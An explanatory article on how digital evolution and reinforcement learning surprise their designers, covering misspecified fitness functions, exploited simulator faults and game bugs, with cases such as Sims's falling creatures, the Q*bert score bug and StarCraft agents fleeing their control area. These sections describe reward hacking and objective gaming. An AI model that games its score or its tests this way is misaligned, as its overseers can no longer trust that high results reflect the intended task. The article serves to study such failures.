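# Surprising behaviors discovered by accident in digital evolution and artificial life

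## What is digital evolution, and how can it surprise the person who programmed it?

Digital evolution is the copying, random variation and selection of programs or data inside a computer. Biologists use it to study evolution more easily than they can in living organisms, and engineers use it to search for designs such as robot gaits, antennas and repairs to faulty software. In an essay on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) compared the structure of a learning machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. In the 1960s and 1970s, John Holland and his students at the University of Michigan developed the genetic algorithm, still the best-known form of digital evolution. Researchers in the neighboring field of artificial life study life-like processes in built systems, mostly software, and often use digital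 evolution to produce them.

People in both fields have long swapped stories about experiments that produced results nobody had planned. Most of the stories below come from two collections. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers; the journal *Artificial Life* published the final version in 2020. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds 26 from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both.

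### One generation, worked through

Evolution needs something that gets copied, variation among the copies, and a reason some copies leave more descendants than others. None of this requires DNA. In digital evolution, the computer copies a genome, which is the data or code it uses to build a program, a body or a controller. A fitness function, which scores each candidate automatically, usually determines which ones reproduce.

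A very small example shows the whole loop. Let each genome be a string of eight ones and zeros, and let its score be the number of ones. Programmers know this exercise as ONEMAX, and OPEAL's *The Canonical Genetic Algorithm*, a programming tutorial, counts it among the most widely used benchmarks for evolving bit strings. Suppose a random number generator has produced these six:

| Name | Genome | Score | Chance per draw | Times drawn |
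|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10000100 | 2 | 11% | 0 |
| B | 11100100 | 4 | 22% | 2 |
| C | 00101000 | 2 | 11% | 1 |
| D | 01000111 | 4 | 22% | 1 |
| E | 00000001 | 1 | 6% | 0 |
| F | 10111010 | 5 | 28% | 2 |

The scores add up to 18, an average of 3. In the simple genetic algorithm that Mitchell describes in *Genetic Algorithms* (1995), the computer now draws parents in pairs. Strings with higher scores are more likely to be drawn, and the same string can be drawn more than once. Here each string's chance is its share of the 18 points. Suppose the computer draws B and D, F and B, and F and C. Strings A and E then leave no offspring.

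The next step is variation. With a set probability, the two parents swap tails at a random point, which is called crossover. Each bit then has a small chance of flipping, which is called mutation. Mitchell's example mutation rate of 0.001 per bit would usually leave all 48 bits here unchanged, so the table below includes two flips to show mutation.

| Parents | Crossover point | Child | After mutation | Score |
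|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | after bit 3 | 11100111 | no change | 6 |
| B and D | after bit 3 | 01000100 | no change | 2 |
| F and B | none | 10111010 | 11111010 | 6 |
| F and B | none | 11100100 | no change | 4 |
| F and C | after bit 5 | 10111000 | no change | 4 |
| F and C | after bit 5 | 00101010 | 00001010 | 2 |

The average has risen from 3 to 4 and the best score from 5 to 6. Selection accounts for the whole rise in the average, because the six drawn parents already averaged 4. Crossover only moves ones from one child to another, but it produced a 6 from two 4s. One mutation added a one and the other removed one, so they had no net effect on the average. The six children now replace the old population and the computer repeats the process. A run commonly lasts 50 to 500 generations or more. Every step involves chance, so two runs with different random seeds will differ in detail.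 Researchers therefore tend to report averages over many runs.

In this loop, the computer works only with the number that the fitness function returns, not with what the programmer wanted. For ONEMAX that makes no difference, because the number measures exactly what the programmer wants. For a legged robot, an example from Lehman and colleagues, the obvious score is the distance covered before the robot falls, which is only a stand-in for walking well.

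### Breeding for a score, or competing for room

Selection by a fitness function resembles horse breeding. The breeder decides that speed matters, mates the fastest horses and hopes for faster foals. Most engineering uses of digital evolution work this way.

Open-ended evolution has no fixed target and no explicit score. The genomes are digital organisms, programs that copy themselves, and they compete for processor time or for memory to copy themselves into. Suppose one program needs 100 processor steps to make a copy, a mutant needs 80, and all programs, including the copies, run at the same speed. After 400 steps, the first has doubled four times, to 16 programs, and the mutant has doubled five times, to 32. Once memory fills up and older programs die to make space, the mutant's descendants crowd out the others, although nobody programmed in a preference for faster copying.

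The two modes can overlap. In Avida, a widely used platform for research on digital organisms, the experimenter can reward organisms that perform certain logical tasks by running them faster, so they copy themselves sooner. The organisms still compete for processor time, but the experimenter favors certain traits, as a breeder would.

Researchers choose between artificial and natural selection according to their purpose, and some think only one of them can keep producing new things. Channon and Damper, in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, argue that purely artificial selection, as in traditional genetic algorithms, is fundamentally inadequate for the long-term evolution of ever more complex systems, and that natural selection is needed. The choice also affects what counts as a surprise. An experimenter who writes a fitness function has an idea of what success looks like, so an odd winner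 stands out, at least if somebody looks. Without a fitness function there is no intended solution, and the surprise is what sort of organism appears at all.

### Four kinds of evolving system

Virtual creatures are simulated bodies with controllers, and body and controller usually evolve together. Karl Sims made the best-known ones in 1994 out of connected blocks. Small neural networks set the torque at each joint based on the creature's sensor readings.

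To evolve a robot controller, researchers keep the robot's body fixed and evolve only the program or network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. They often run the evolution in simulation, which is much faster than real time, and then load the result onto a physical robot. Because the controller evolved in the simulator, any difference between the simulator and the real world can affect how the robot behaves.

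Evolved programs come from genetic programming, in which the genome is itself a piece of software. GenProg, for instance, takes a program with a bug, generates variants, and scores each by how many test cases it passes. Recent systems use a large language model to generate the variants, though an automatic score still determines which ones survive. Dharna and colleagues explain that such a model can make large, coherent edits, whereas older methods made small random ones. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves short programs for mathematical problems, is one of these newer systems.

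Digital organisms live in systems such as Avida and its predecessor Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built in 1990. In Tierra, the copying operation is deliberately unreliable, so mutations arise as organisms reproduce. Researchers use such systems to watch evolution under controlled conditions, much as microbiologists use bacteria.

### Why reading the code is not enough

The genetic algorithm above has five steps, so it seems odd that it could surprise anyone, especially the programmer who wrote them.

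Programs much simpler than digital evolution can also surprise the people who write them. Langton's ant, a classic artificial life program, moves one cell at a time on a grid of black and white cells, following only two rules. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant ends up building a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. Neither rule describes a highway, and the practical way to learn that one will appear is to run the program.

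Lehman and colleagues cite Turing's 1936 work for the general point that the outcome of many programs cannot be known without running them. Turing proved that no single procedure can settle, for every possible program, questions such as whether it will ever print a given symbol. His proof has little bearing on one experiment of 500 generations with a known random seed, which is finite and will come out the same way each time. Such an experiment is still hard to predict in practice, because nobody knows a general shortcut that gives the result with less work than the run itself.

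Checking every candidate in advance also becomes impractical as genomes get longer. The eight-bit strings above allow only 256 genomes, which a person could list in an afternoon. But when the political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple two-player game, each strategy took 70 bits. That allows 2 to the power of 70 strategies, about a billion trillion, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 37,000 years to examine them all. The evolutionary run visits a tiny part of this space, and chance helps determine which part.

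Turing gave a more everyday explanation in the 1950 essay, where he answered an objection, derived from Ada Lovelace's remarks on Charles Babbage's planned computer, that a machine can never surprise its makers. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect of them. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, that a person who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Similarly, someone who writes an evolutionary algorithm knows its rules but has yet to work out their consequences.

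### Surprise belongs to the observer

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as "observing an outcome that significantly differs from expectations", whether the expectations come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. They add that surprise is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. The same run may therefore surprise a newcomer but not a more experienced colleague. They also report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, yet still get comical results from a first attempt in a new simulator.

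Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère had earlier tried to make the observer's surprise part of a test for emergence, a word they thought their field used too freely. *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* proposed three conditions, and a longer version, *Design, Observation, Surprise!*, came out in *Artificial Life* in 1999. First, a designer builds the system by specifying local interactions in one language, such as the ant's rules for turning and painting. Second, an observer who fully knows the design describes the system's overall behavior in a different language, using terms such as "highway". Third, the observer is surprised because the causal link between the local interactions and the overall behavior is not obvious to them. The surprise has to last, since people are easily surprised for a moment.

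Their verdicts depend heavily on the observer. The ant passes, as does a simulated wasp colony that builds realistic nests from a table of simple rules for placing bricks. A wall-following robot fails, because anyone who knows that it combines wall seeking with obstacle avoidance can predict what it will do. Simulated birds that flock by three steering rules passed when Craig Reynolds presented them in 1987. By 1999, Ronald and colleagues thought one could say that the same program no longer did, because computer graphics had made such flocking familiar.

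In their follow-up paper *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001), Ronald and Sipper distinguish three grades of surprise: none, "unsurprising surprise" that stays within known bounds, and "surprising surprise" that takes the observer completely aback. Evolved robots normally cause unsurprising surprise. Ronald and Sipper imagine an engineer who evolves a robot that picks up 72% of the litter on an office floor. The engineer expected the robot to work but cannot explain how it does so in terms of its sensors and motors.

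The emergence test is stricter than the 2020 definition, and many of the best-known anecdotes would fail it while still properly counting as surprises. A researcher whose simulator contains an unknown bug is not "fully aware of the design", and the astonishment usually fades soon after somebody finds the bug. The looser 2020 definition is more useful for anyone who wants to know what an evolving system might do unexpectedly, because an exploit (a way to score well through a flaw in the score, the simulator or the test) does its damage before anyone has explained it.

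The looser definition leaves the evidence exposed to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. If mutation could also lengthen the bit strings, a programmer hoping for eight ones in a row would instead find, after some hundreds of generations, a population of enormous strings that are half zeros, because a 40-bit string with 20 ones scores higher than a perfect 8. Told this way, the outcome sounds inevitable. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this effect and say that experimenters are generally well placed to report their own surprise. That seems fair, but a story can also become more striking as people remember and retell it, and many of these stories had passed by word of mouth for years.

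Ronald and colleagues suggested that a system's author might record expectations before running it, which would turn their test into "Design (Expectations), Observation, Surprise". Other people could then check how far the outcome departed from those expectations. The anecdotes in the two collections mostly rely on what researchers said afterwards.

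## What happens when evolution maximizes exactly what it was scored on?

Many of the surprises come from experiments in which the simulator and the algorithm worked as intended, but the score selected for something other than what the researchers meant it to. Lehman and colleagues call these cases misspecified fitness functions. They think this is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users, though they base that on experience rather than a count.

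### Creatures that fell instead of walking

Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to travel over land in a simulated world with gravity and a floor with friction. He scored each creature on its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or bodies that pushed themselves along like snakes, but his first attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some somersaulted on the way down, which prolonged their horizontal movement.

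An example with invented numbers shows why falling scored so well. If a rigid tower 10 m tall, with its center of mass 5 m up, topples about its foot, its center of mass ends up near the ground and about 5 m to one side. Over ten seconds, that is an average of 0.5 m/s with no locomotion. The fall fits easily within that time, since a tower of this height that starts one degree off vertical lands after a little over four seconds. A 20 m tower would average 1 m/s.

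Every mutation that makes such a tower taller therefore raises its score, while a mutation that gives a crawling creature half of a useful leg may not help it at all. Sims's searches were short by modern standards. He typically kept 300 creatures, let the best fifth survive, and ran 50 to 100 generations, so one run tested at most about 30,000 bodies. In a search of that size, a trick that needs only height is likely to turn up before a gait that needs limbs, joints and timing to work together. Lehman and colleagues argue more generally that exploiting a loophole in a misspecified score is often simpler than doing the task.

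To stop tall creatures from gaining speed by falling over, Sims let each one collapse before measurement began. The simulator first ran the body without friction or muscle forces until its center of mass had sunk as low as it would go, which left no height to turn into movement. After Sims also fixed some unrelated bugs in the physics code, later runs produced creatures that crawled, hopped or moved like inchworms.

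Sims guarded other scores in similar ways. For swimming, he gave extra weight to speed in the last part of the test, so that a single push at the start would not win. In a later contest, two creatures competed for a cube, and he made taller creatures start further back so that they could not simply fall onto it. On his web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims points viewers to "bloopers" that show the unexpected methods of cheating.

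### Two scores for jumping

Peter Krcah built on Sims's work in a different simulator, and in 2008 he published experiments that included breeding creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached during the test. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well without moving, because its center of gravity was high from the start.

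Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower keeps its lowest block on the floor and scores nothing, so the new score closed the first loophole. In the next experiments, some creatures were again extremely tall, and they scored nearly ten times better than before.

Krcah watched the creatures and saw that they were not jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, which swung the foot, the block the computer was tracking, up into the air.

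The table below compares three bodies under the two scores. The small creature's height and jump are Krcah's results. The two 70 cm bodies are invented for illustration.

| Body | What it does | First score: peak height of center of gravity | Second score: peak height of the block that started lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small jumper, 15 cm tall | Jumps 7 cm | About 15 cm | 7 cm |
| Tower, 70 cm tall | Stands still | 35 cm | 0 cm |
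| Pole with a heavy head, 70 cm tall | Falls and turns over | About 60 cm | About 70 cm |

Krcah wanted to measure the clearance under the whole body, but the height of the block that starts lowest indicates this only while the creature stays upright. Once the creature turns over, the score measures the length of the pole, so a longer pole scores higher, just as a taller tower did under the first rule.

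Sims had already used a better rule in 1994, scoring jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part at each moment. Under this rule, a static tower scores zero, and so does a pole that turns over with its head resting on the floor. The rule might still favor tall creatures, because a pole that kicked hard enough to swing level before its head landed would briefly have its whole body off the ground, at a height that depended partly on how tall it was at the start. The rule doesn't exclude such a creature, but it would take an experiment to find out whether one would evolve.

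### A lens system 23 meters long

Falling towers were within the written rules, and so was an evolved lens design that beat the best human entries in a competition but was far too big to be useful.

The competition, held at a 1990 conference of lens designers, asked for four lenses of ordinary glass with spherical surfaces and a combined focal length of 100 mm. Entrants had to minimize the average size, over three angles of incoming light, of the blur spot, the smudge that a lens system makes of a single point of light. *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, 2002) reprints the rules, which set a minimum glass thickness of 2 mm but "no upper limit on the size of the lens". The eleven best human entries fell into two families of similar designs, and the organizers concluded that these were probably the best possible.

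*Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) reported an evolved design with a blur spot of 0.00167 mm, 23% smaller than the best human entry's 0.00218 mm. The evolved system was also 23 m long, and according to Lehman and colleagues, one of its lenses was more than 20 m thick.

Lehman and colleagues say that this design outperformed the earlier ones by a factor of two, but this does not match the lens team's own figure. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005) likewise call the evolved solutions to this problem only "slightly better" than the human ones. The factor of two may come from another lens by the same team, which had about half the blur of the human design it was compared with.

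The missing size limit also let in an absurdly large design without any gain in sharpness. In their 2002 search, Beaulieu and colleagues limited each lens and gap to 250 mm. Their best design was about 57 cm long from the first glass surface to the last. It beat the best human entry by 23%, and by 34% after a second round of evolution.

The other lens is more instructive because its designers worked from a proper specification. A client wanted an imaging lens for a digital sensor and set limits on its length, the width of its parts, the viewing distance and image sharpness. Human experts spent about 40 hours on a design that barely met the requirements. An evolved design also met them, and it focused light to a spot almost half the size.

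Thibault and colleagues then simulated manufacturing by making 20 virtual copies of each lens with typical small errors in thickness, alignment and glass quality. The errors enlarged the human design's spot by 300% on average and the evolved design's by 850%. After manufacturing, 90% of lenses would have a spot below 32 micrometers with the human design and below 63 micrometers with the evolved one, so the evolved design lost its advantage. The score did not include sensitivity to manufacturing errors, which the human designers had allowed for without being told to.

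### Atoms in one place and impossible rocks

William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping for something like the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The evolutionary search scored each arrangement using the physicists' well-tested model of the energy between carbon atoms. It soon found very low-energy arrangements in which every atom sat at the same point in space.

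The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. Atoms repel each other strongly at very short distances, but the model evidently did not represent this when the distance was zero. People who use such a model to study plausible molecules would have little reason to notice. The physicists patched the model to rule out overlapping atoms, and the next search again returned excellent energies, this time by violating a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues cite no publication for the episode, so the account relies on the participants' memories.

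Geophysicists set off controlled explosions and use the echoes to infer what lies underground. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues evolved candidate underground layouts and scored them with a standard criterion from the field, based on how the waves align. The best layouts scored very highly, but an expert saw chaotic heaps of many-sided rocks and declared that they could not pass for a solution "by anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

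Different underground layouts can produce similar echoes. Geologists choose among them partly by knowing what rock formations normally look like, but the criterion didn't include that knowledge. Schoenauer and his co-authors titled their 1999 paper on the work *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers*, presenting such failures as a way to find flaws in a fitness function.

### Goodhart's law and the things experts leave out

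Lehman and colleagues attribute the lens, carbon and seismic cases to experts' unstated knowledge. Some solutions seem so ridiculous that specialists never think to forbid them. This omission is harmless when the candidates come from other specialists. A lens competition can safely leave size unlimited as long as every entrant would reject a 23 m lens on sight.

Thibault and colleagues remark that the shape of a lens is also difficult to put into numbers and has more to do with the designer's "personal feeling". By contrast, they thought sensitivity to manufacturing errors could easily become a second score, so that kind of omission is easy to fix once someone notices it.

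Lehman and colleagues also compare these cases to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is usually summarized as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Exam results, for example, may be a fair guide to the quality of teaching until a government ties school budgets to them, which gives schools a reason to coach pupils for the exam.

Krcah's first score shows how the same thing happens in an evolutionary search. Krcah had in mind creatures of similar height and build. Among such creatures, those whose center of gravity rises highest really are the best jumpers. But selection favors any body with a higher score, and growing taller is one way to get a higher score. If tall bodies appear and spread, as they did in Krcah's search, the score no longer has anything to do with jumping.

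The comparison with human institutions is limited because a head teacher who drills pupils for an exam knows what the exam is for. Sims's program, like any search of this kind, selected creatures by score alone, so the falling creatures were not evading any instruction. The term "cheating" is common in this field and convenient, but it describes how the result looked to the experimenter.

### Were the designers just careless?

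These loopholes all look obvious afterwards, so it is fair to ask whether the researchers were careless. For some of the first scores, that criticism is reasonable. Sims had already warned in print that creatures could reach high speeds by falling over, yet Krcah, who was building on that work, still chose a first score that rewarded height. The lens team had used a size limit in 2002, so it knew how to write one.

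Carelessness explains the second attempts less well. Krcah revised his score to stop the static towers, and it did. The physicists who patched the carbon model were experts on the subject and had just seen their model fail. Both repairs dealt with the known exploit, but the next search found another, unforeseen one. Carelessness explains the imaging lens even less well, because professionals had written a detailed list of requirements and the evolved lens met it.

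The lens competition also shows that an omission can look reasonable at the time. According to Gagné and colleagues, people believed the best 1990 entries were global optima, meaning no better design existed. Those entries were modest in size, and the best was about 35 cm long between its outer glass surfaces. Anyone who believed they were optimal had little reason to worry about much larger systems.

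These examples cannot show how often a revised score fails. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and a score that works on the first or second attempt seldom makes a good story. Sims's settling period, for example, seems to have ended the falling problem. But the cases do show that even an expert who has just seen one score fail can still write another flawed one. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to distrust their fitness functions, expect several rounds of correction, and examine each design as an opponent would.

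Reinforcement learning, in which a single agent improves by trial and error on a numerical reward, has the same problem. Dharna and colleagues describe models trained this way as exceptionally prone to hacking their objectives. In a simple case from 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 m in radius around its starting point, because it earned reward on half of each lap and lost none on the other half.

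## How do evolved creatures and players exploit faults in simulators and games?

Some evolved behaviors work only because a simulator or game computes something wrongly. For example, the physicists' model gave a falsely low energy to carbon atoms stacked on one point. Sims's tall creatures exploited no such fault when they fell over, because they would fall over in the real world too.

When evolution exploits a fault in a simulator, Lehman and colleagues call it "unintended debugging". People who build simulators mostly have ordinary motion in mind. An evolutionary search tries thousands of bodies and movements that nobody would think to check, and if an error raises the score, genomes that trigger it spread.

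### Swimmers with free energy

For his swimming creatures, Sims turned off gravity, added water resistance and rewarded speed. His first simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This is nearly accurate for slow motion, but errors build up in faster motion. Some creatures evolved to exploit these errors by rapidly twitching small body parts, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

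A weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. Call the weight's distance from its resting point x, its velocity v, and the rate at which it swings ω, in radians per second, so that a full swing takes 2π/ω seconds. For a weight of 1 kg, the total energy is

E = ½v² + ½ω²x².

The first term is the energy of motion and the second is the energy stored in the stretched spring. A real spring without friction keeps trading one for the other, and E never changes. With a time step of Δt, Euler's method computes

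new x = x + vΔt

new v = v − ω²xΔt.

Putting these into the formula for E and multiplying out gives two terms, +ω²xvΔt and −ω²xvΔt, that cancel. What remains is

new E = (1 + (ωΔt)²) × E.

Every step therefore adds energy, wherever the weight is. For example, suppose the spring is stretched and the weight is released from rest 1 m from its resting point, with ω = 20 and Δt = 0.01 s. The spring holds 200 joules. Because the starting velocity is zero, the first step of Euler's method leaves the weight where it was, so the spring still holds all 200 joules. But the same step also gives the weight a speed of 4 m/s, which adds 8 joules of kinetic energy and brings the total to 208.

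The gain compounds from step to step. These illustrative numbers, which are not Sims's, show the energy after one simulated second:

| Spring | Steps of 0.01 s | Steps of 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, ω = 2 (a swing every 3 seconds) | Up 4% | Up 0.4% |
| Fast, ω = 20 (about 3 swings a second) | About 50 times the starting energy | Up 49% |

The gain per step grows with the square of ω, so making the motion ten times faster makes the gain a hundred times larger. A simulator that looks accurate on a slow paddling stroke can therefore be badly wrong about a twitch. Shorter steps reduce the error, but steps one tenth as long need ten times the computing, and a typical Sims run already took about three hours on a 32-processor parallel computer.

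The rules for muscles probably explain why the twitching parts were small. Sims made a muscle's maximum strength proportional to the cross-section of the parts it joined, while a part's mass grew with its volume. Halving every dimension of a part cuts its muscle strength to a quarter but its mass to an eighth, so it can accelerate about twice as fast.

By the time Sims published the work in 1994, he had replaced Euler's method with the Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which evaluates the forces several times within each step, estimates the error and adjusts the step length to match. With the classic fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, a close relative, the fast spring in the table loses less than 0.01% of its energy per second at the longer step. No creature can swim faster by triggering this small loss. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, even round-off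 errors.

His jumping creatures exploited a fault in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, an error in the simulator threw its whole body into the air. A real animal gets no more energy from bumping its knees together than it puts into moving them, so the energy for these jumps also came from nowhere.

### Robots that sank into the floor

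Nick Cheney and his colleagues later evolved soft robots built from small cells, some of which expanded and contracted like muscle. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how short its time steps needed to be from the number of cells in a body. It used short steps for bodies with many cells, which were presumed less stable, and long steps for bodies with few.

The search produced robots with only a few cells, so the simulator used long time steps. Within one step, the bottom cells could pass through the floor before the simulator checked for a collision. At the next check, the simulator detected a cell inside the ground and pushed it out with an upward force. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

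A cell moving down at 1 m/s sinks 1 mm into the floor during a step of 0.001 s, and 10 mm during a step of 0.01 s. If the corrective force grows in proportion to depth, as a spring's does, the floor gives the deeper cell a hundred times as much energy when pushing it back up. If the cell was just touching the floor when the step began, this free energy is (ωΔt)² times its kinetic energy, as with the spring, but ω now depends on the stiffness of the floor and the mass of the cell.

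Unlike Sims's final simulator, which set the length of the time step by the estimated error, Cheney's set it by the number of cells in the creature. That number was part of the design under selection, so a genome could in effect control how accurately its body was simulated. Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a creature, adjusted the calculation of the time step and increased the damping for cells in contact with the ground.

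Evolved creatures can also exploit faults in off-the-shelf physics engines. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, a review that includes a re-implementation of Sims's work, aimed to show how such engines could be used to evolve creatures and to describe their deficiencies and pitfalls. In the video game NERO, released in 2005, players train teams of robots that evolve during play, and they can put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls, because of a little-known bug in Torque, the game's engine. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots evolved to walk around the walls.

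### Numbers too large for the software

Some faults appear only at extreme values. In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt evolved programs to control a system that stops landing aircraft. An incoming plane catches a cable, and a computer sets the braking force on the two drums from which the cable unwinds. As Feldt (1998) described in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, the program had to smoothly stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kg arriving at 30 to 100 m/s, without exceeding the limits of the brakes, the airframe or the pilot.

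Feldt expected this to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no mistake in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. When it calculated the force on the aircraft's hook, a number too large to store rolled over to zero, as a five-digit car odometer goes from 99,999 to 00,000. A program that braked with enormous force was therefore sometimes recorded as applying none, which meant no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot, and so a perfect score.

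The calculation probably stored or converted the force as a whole number somewhere, since whole-number formats roll over when a value grows too large. In standard floating-point arithmetic, the value would become infinity instead, so Lehman and colleagues are probably not quite right to call this a floating-point overflow.

The fault matters more because Feldt was studying how redundancy can protect software from errors. Several programs do the same job, and if they fail on different inputs, the majority can outvote the one that is wrong. He evolved 80 controllers, five for each of 16 settings, and tested them on 10,000 cases. An error in the simulator defeats this protection because all 80 programs evolve against the same false physics. Feldt made the same general point in the 1998 paper, where he called the evaluation environment a single point of failure and said it was crucial that it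 be free from errors.

A student project from the same year crashed rival programs with large numbers. Students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The designers of one entry, an evolved neural network, gave its output units an exponential function so that it could choose squares anywhere on the board. Modest signals inside the network could then produce huge coordinates. For instance, a signal of 14 becomes about 1.2 million.

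The evolved player won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Storing every square of a board a million squares on each side takes about a terabyte at one byte per square, thousands of times the memory of a 1997 desktop computer.

The fault here was in the other players' programs, not the game's rules, since a distant move is presumably legal on an infinite board. An opponent that stored only the occupied squares would have been safe, and would probably have beaten a player that had wasted its first move.

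### A million points in Q\*bert

The best-documented case involves the commercial game Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing each cube's color by landing on it while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested an evolution strategy on Q\*bert and seven other Atari games. An evolution strategy is an old form of digital evolution in which the genome is a list of numbers. Here the list held the roughly 1.7 million connection weights of a neural network that took in the screen image and chose the joystick movement.

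In each generation the computer made 798 copies of the current network, added random noise to each copy's weights, and had each copy play a game. It then averaged the weights of the 50 highest-scoring copies, giving the better ones more influence, to get the starting network for the next generation. The researchers trained three times on each game, using 400 processors for ten hours each time.

Two of the researchers' other choices made more strategies worth evolving. Test games continued after the player lost its first life, so a strategy could sacrifice lives for points. The researchers also used raw scores, whereas reinforcement learning experiments sometimes cap the reward for any one event.

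One evolved player collected a few points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed it to its death. The kill earned enough points for an extra life, so the player could repeat the cycle. Chrabaszcz and colleagues state that the player loses a life each time and wins it back. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write instead that the game fails to count the loss and that this is a known bug. If the first account is right, the trick exploits only the game's generous scoring, as Krcah's towers exploited his first score for jumping.

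The other player clearly triggered a bug. It completed the first level and then hopped from cube to cube in what looked like a random pattern. The game did not move on to the second level, and the cubes began to blink. The score rose to nearly a million points before the time limit, while the previous record for such systems was around 24,000. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved this way.

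The trick was unreliable. The researchers tested the finished network 30 times, each time starting after a short random delay. Eight games scored near a million and 22 scored low. Their average, roughly 263,000, matches the mean the paper reports for its best training run. The other two training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

The bug would not have appeared in a shorter experiment. After two hours of training, none of the three runs averaged more than 8,000 points. The researchers' version of a rival evolution strategy from OpenAI, trained for the same ten hours, reached at most 12,775. The same algorithm also got stuck in mediocre play in other games. In the submarine game Seaquest, it evolved players that sank to the sea floor, fired left and right, and soon died from lack of oxygen.

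Lehman and colleagues add that even the original developers of Q\*bert, though of a different version, did not know of the bug after decades of play. In BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, said that he was not familiar with the ported code and doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way. It is not very surprising that he didn't know of the bug, since somebody else may have introduced it. It is more significant that, as far as anyone knows, no player had ever found it.

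Whether a score earned through a bug counts as a success depends on the purpose of the experiment. It does if the goal is the highest possible score in this version of Q\*bert, and human players have long shared tricks for getting unlimited lives. But it is a poor measure of general skill, because a network that scores a million points by making the cubes blink may play the next level badly.

Reinforcement learning agents exploit game software in similar ways. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to surf on top of boxes and to force ramps out through the walls. Dharna and colleagues report another case from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit of a small army. In the first experiments without extra rewards for intermediate progress, Jakob Foerster and his colleagues saw the rewards rise and thought the agents were learning to fight. When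 they looked at the behavior, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the benchmark controlled them. StarCraft's own computer player then took over the units and fought competently. The designers changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

### A player that put out the fireballs

In all these cases, people wrote the faulty code and could in principle find the faulty line. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) evolved a player inside a neural network's learned imitation of a game, where a fault can't be traced to a line of code.

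The real game was a scenario in the shooter Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player steps left or right to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, which is about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. Together the two networks formed a substitute for the game, so the player could practice without running the real one.

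The player had only 1,088 adjustable numbers. Ha and Schmidhuber evolved them with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which combinations of changes tend to improve fitness and samples more candidates in those directions. Each generation had 64 candidates, and each candidate's fitness was its average score over 16 games.

In the first experiments, one evolved player moved in a way that sometimes kept the monsters in the learned game from ever firing. Even when a fireball began to form, the player's movements made it fade away. Neither is possible in the real Doom.

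Two features of the setup made the exploit easy to find. The predicting network was trained only on random play, so its predictions were least reliable in situations that random play seldom produces. A search for high scores can lead the player into those situations. The player also received the predicting network's internal state as part of its input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory, whereas a human player sees only the screen.

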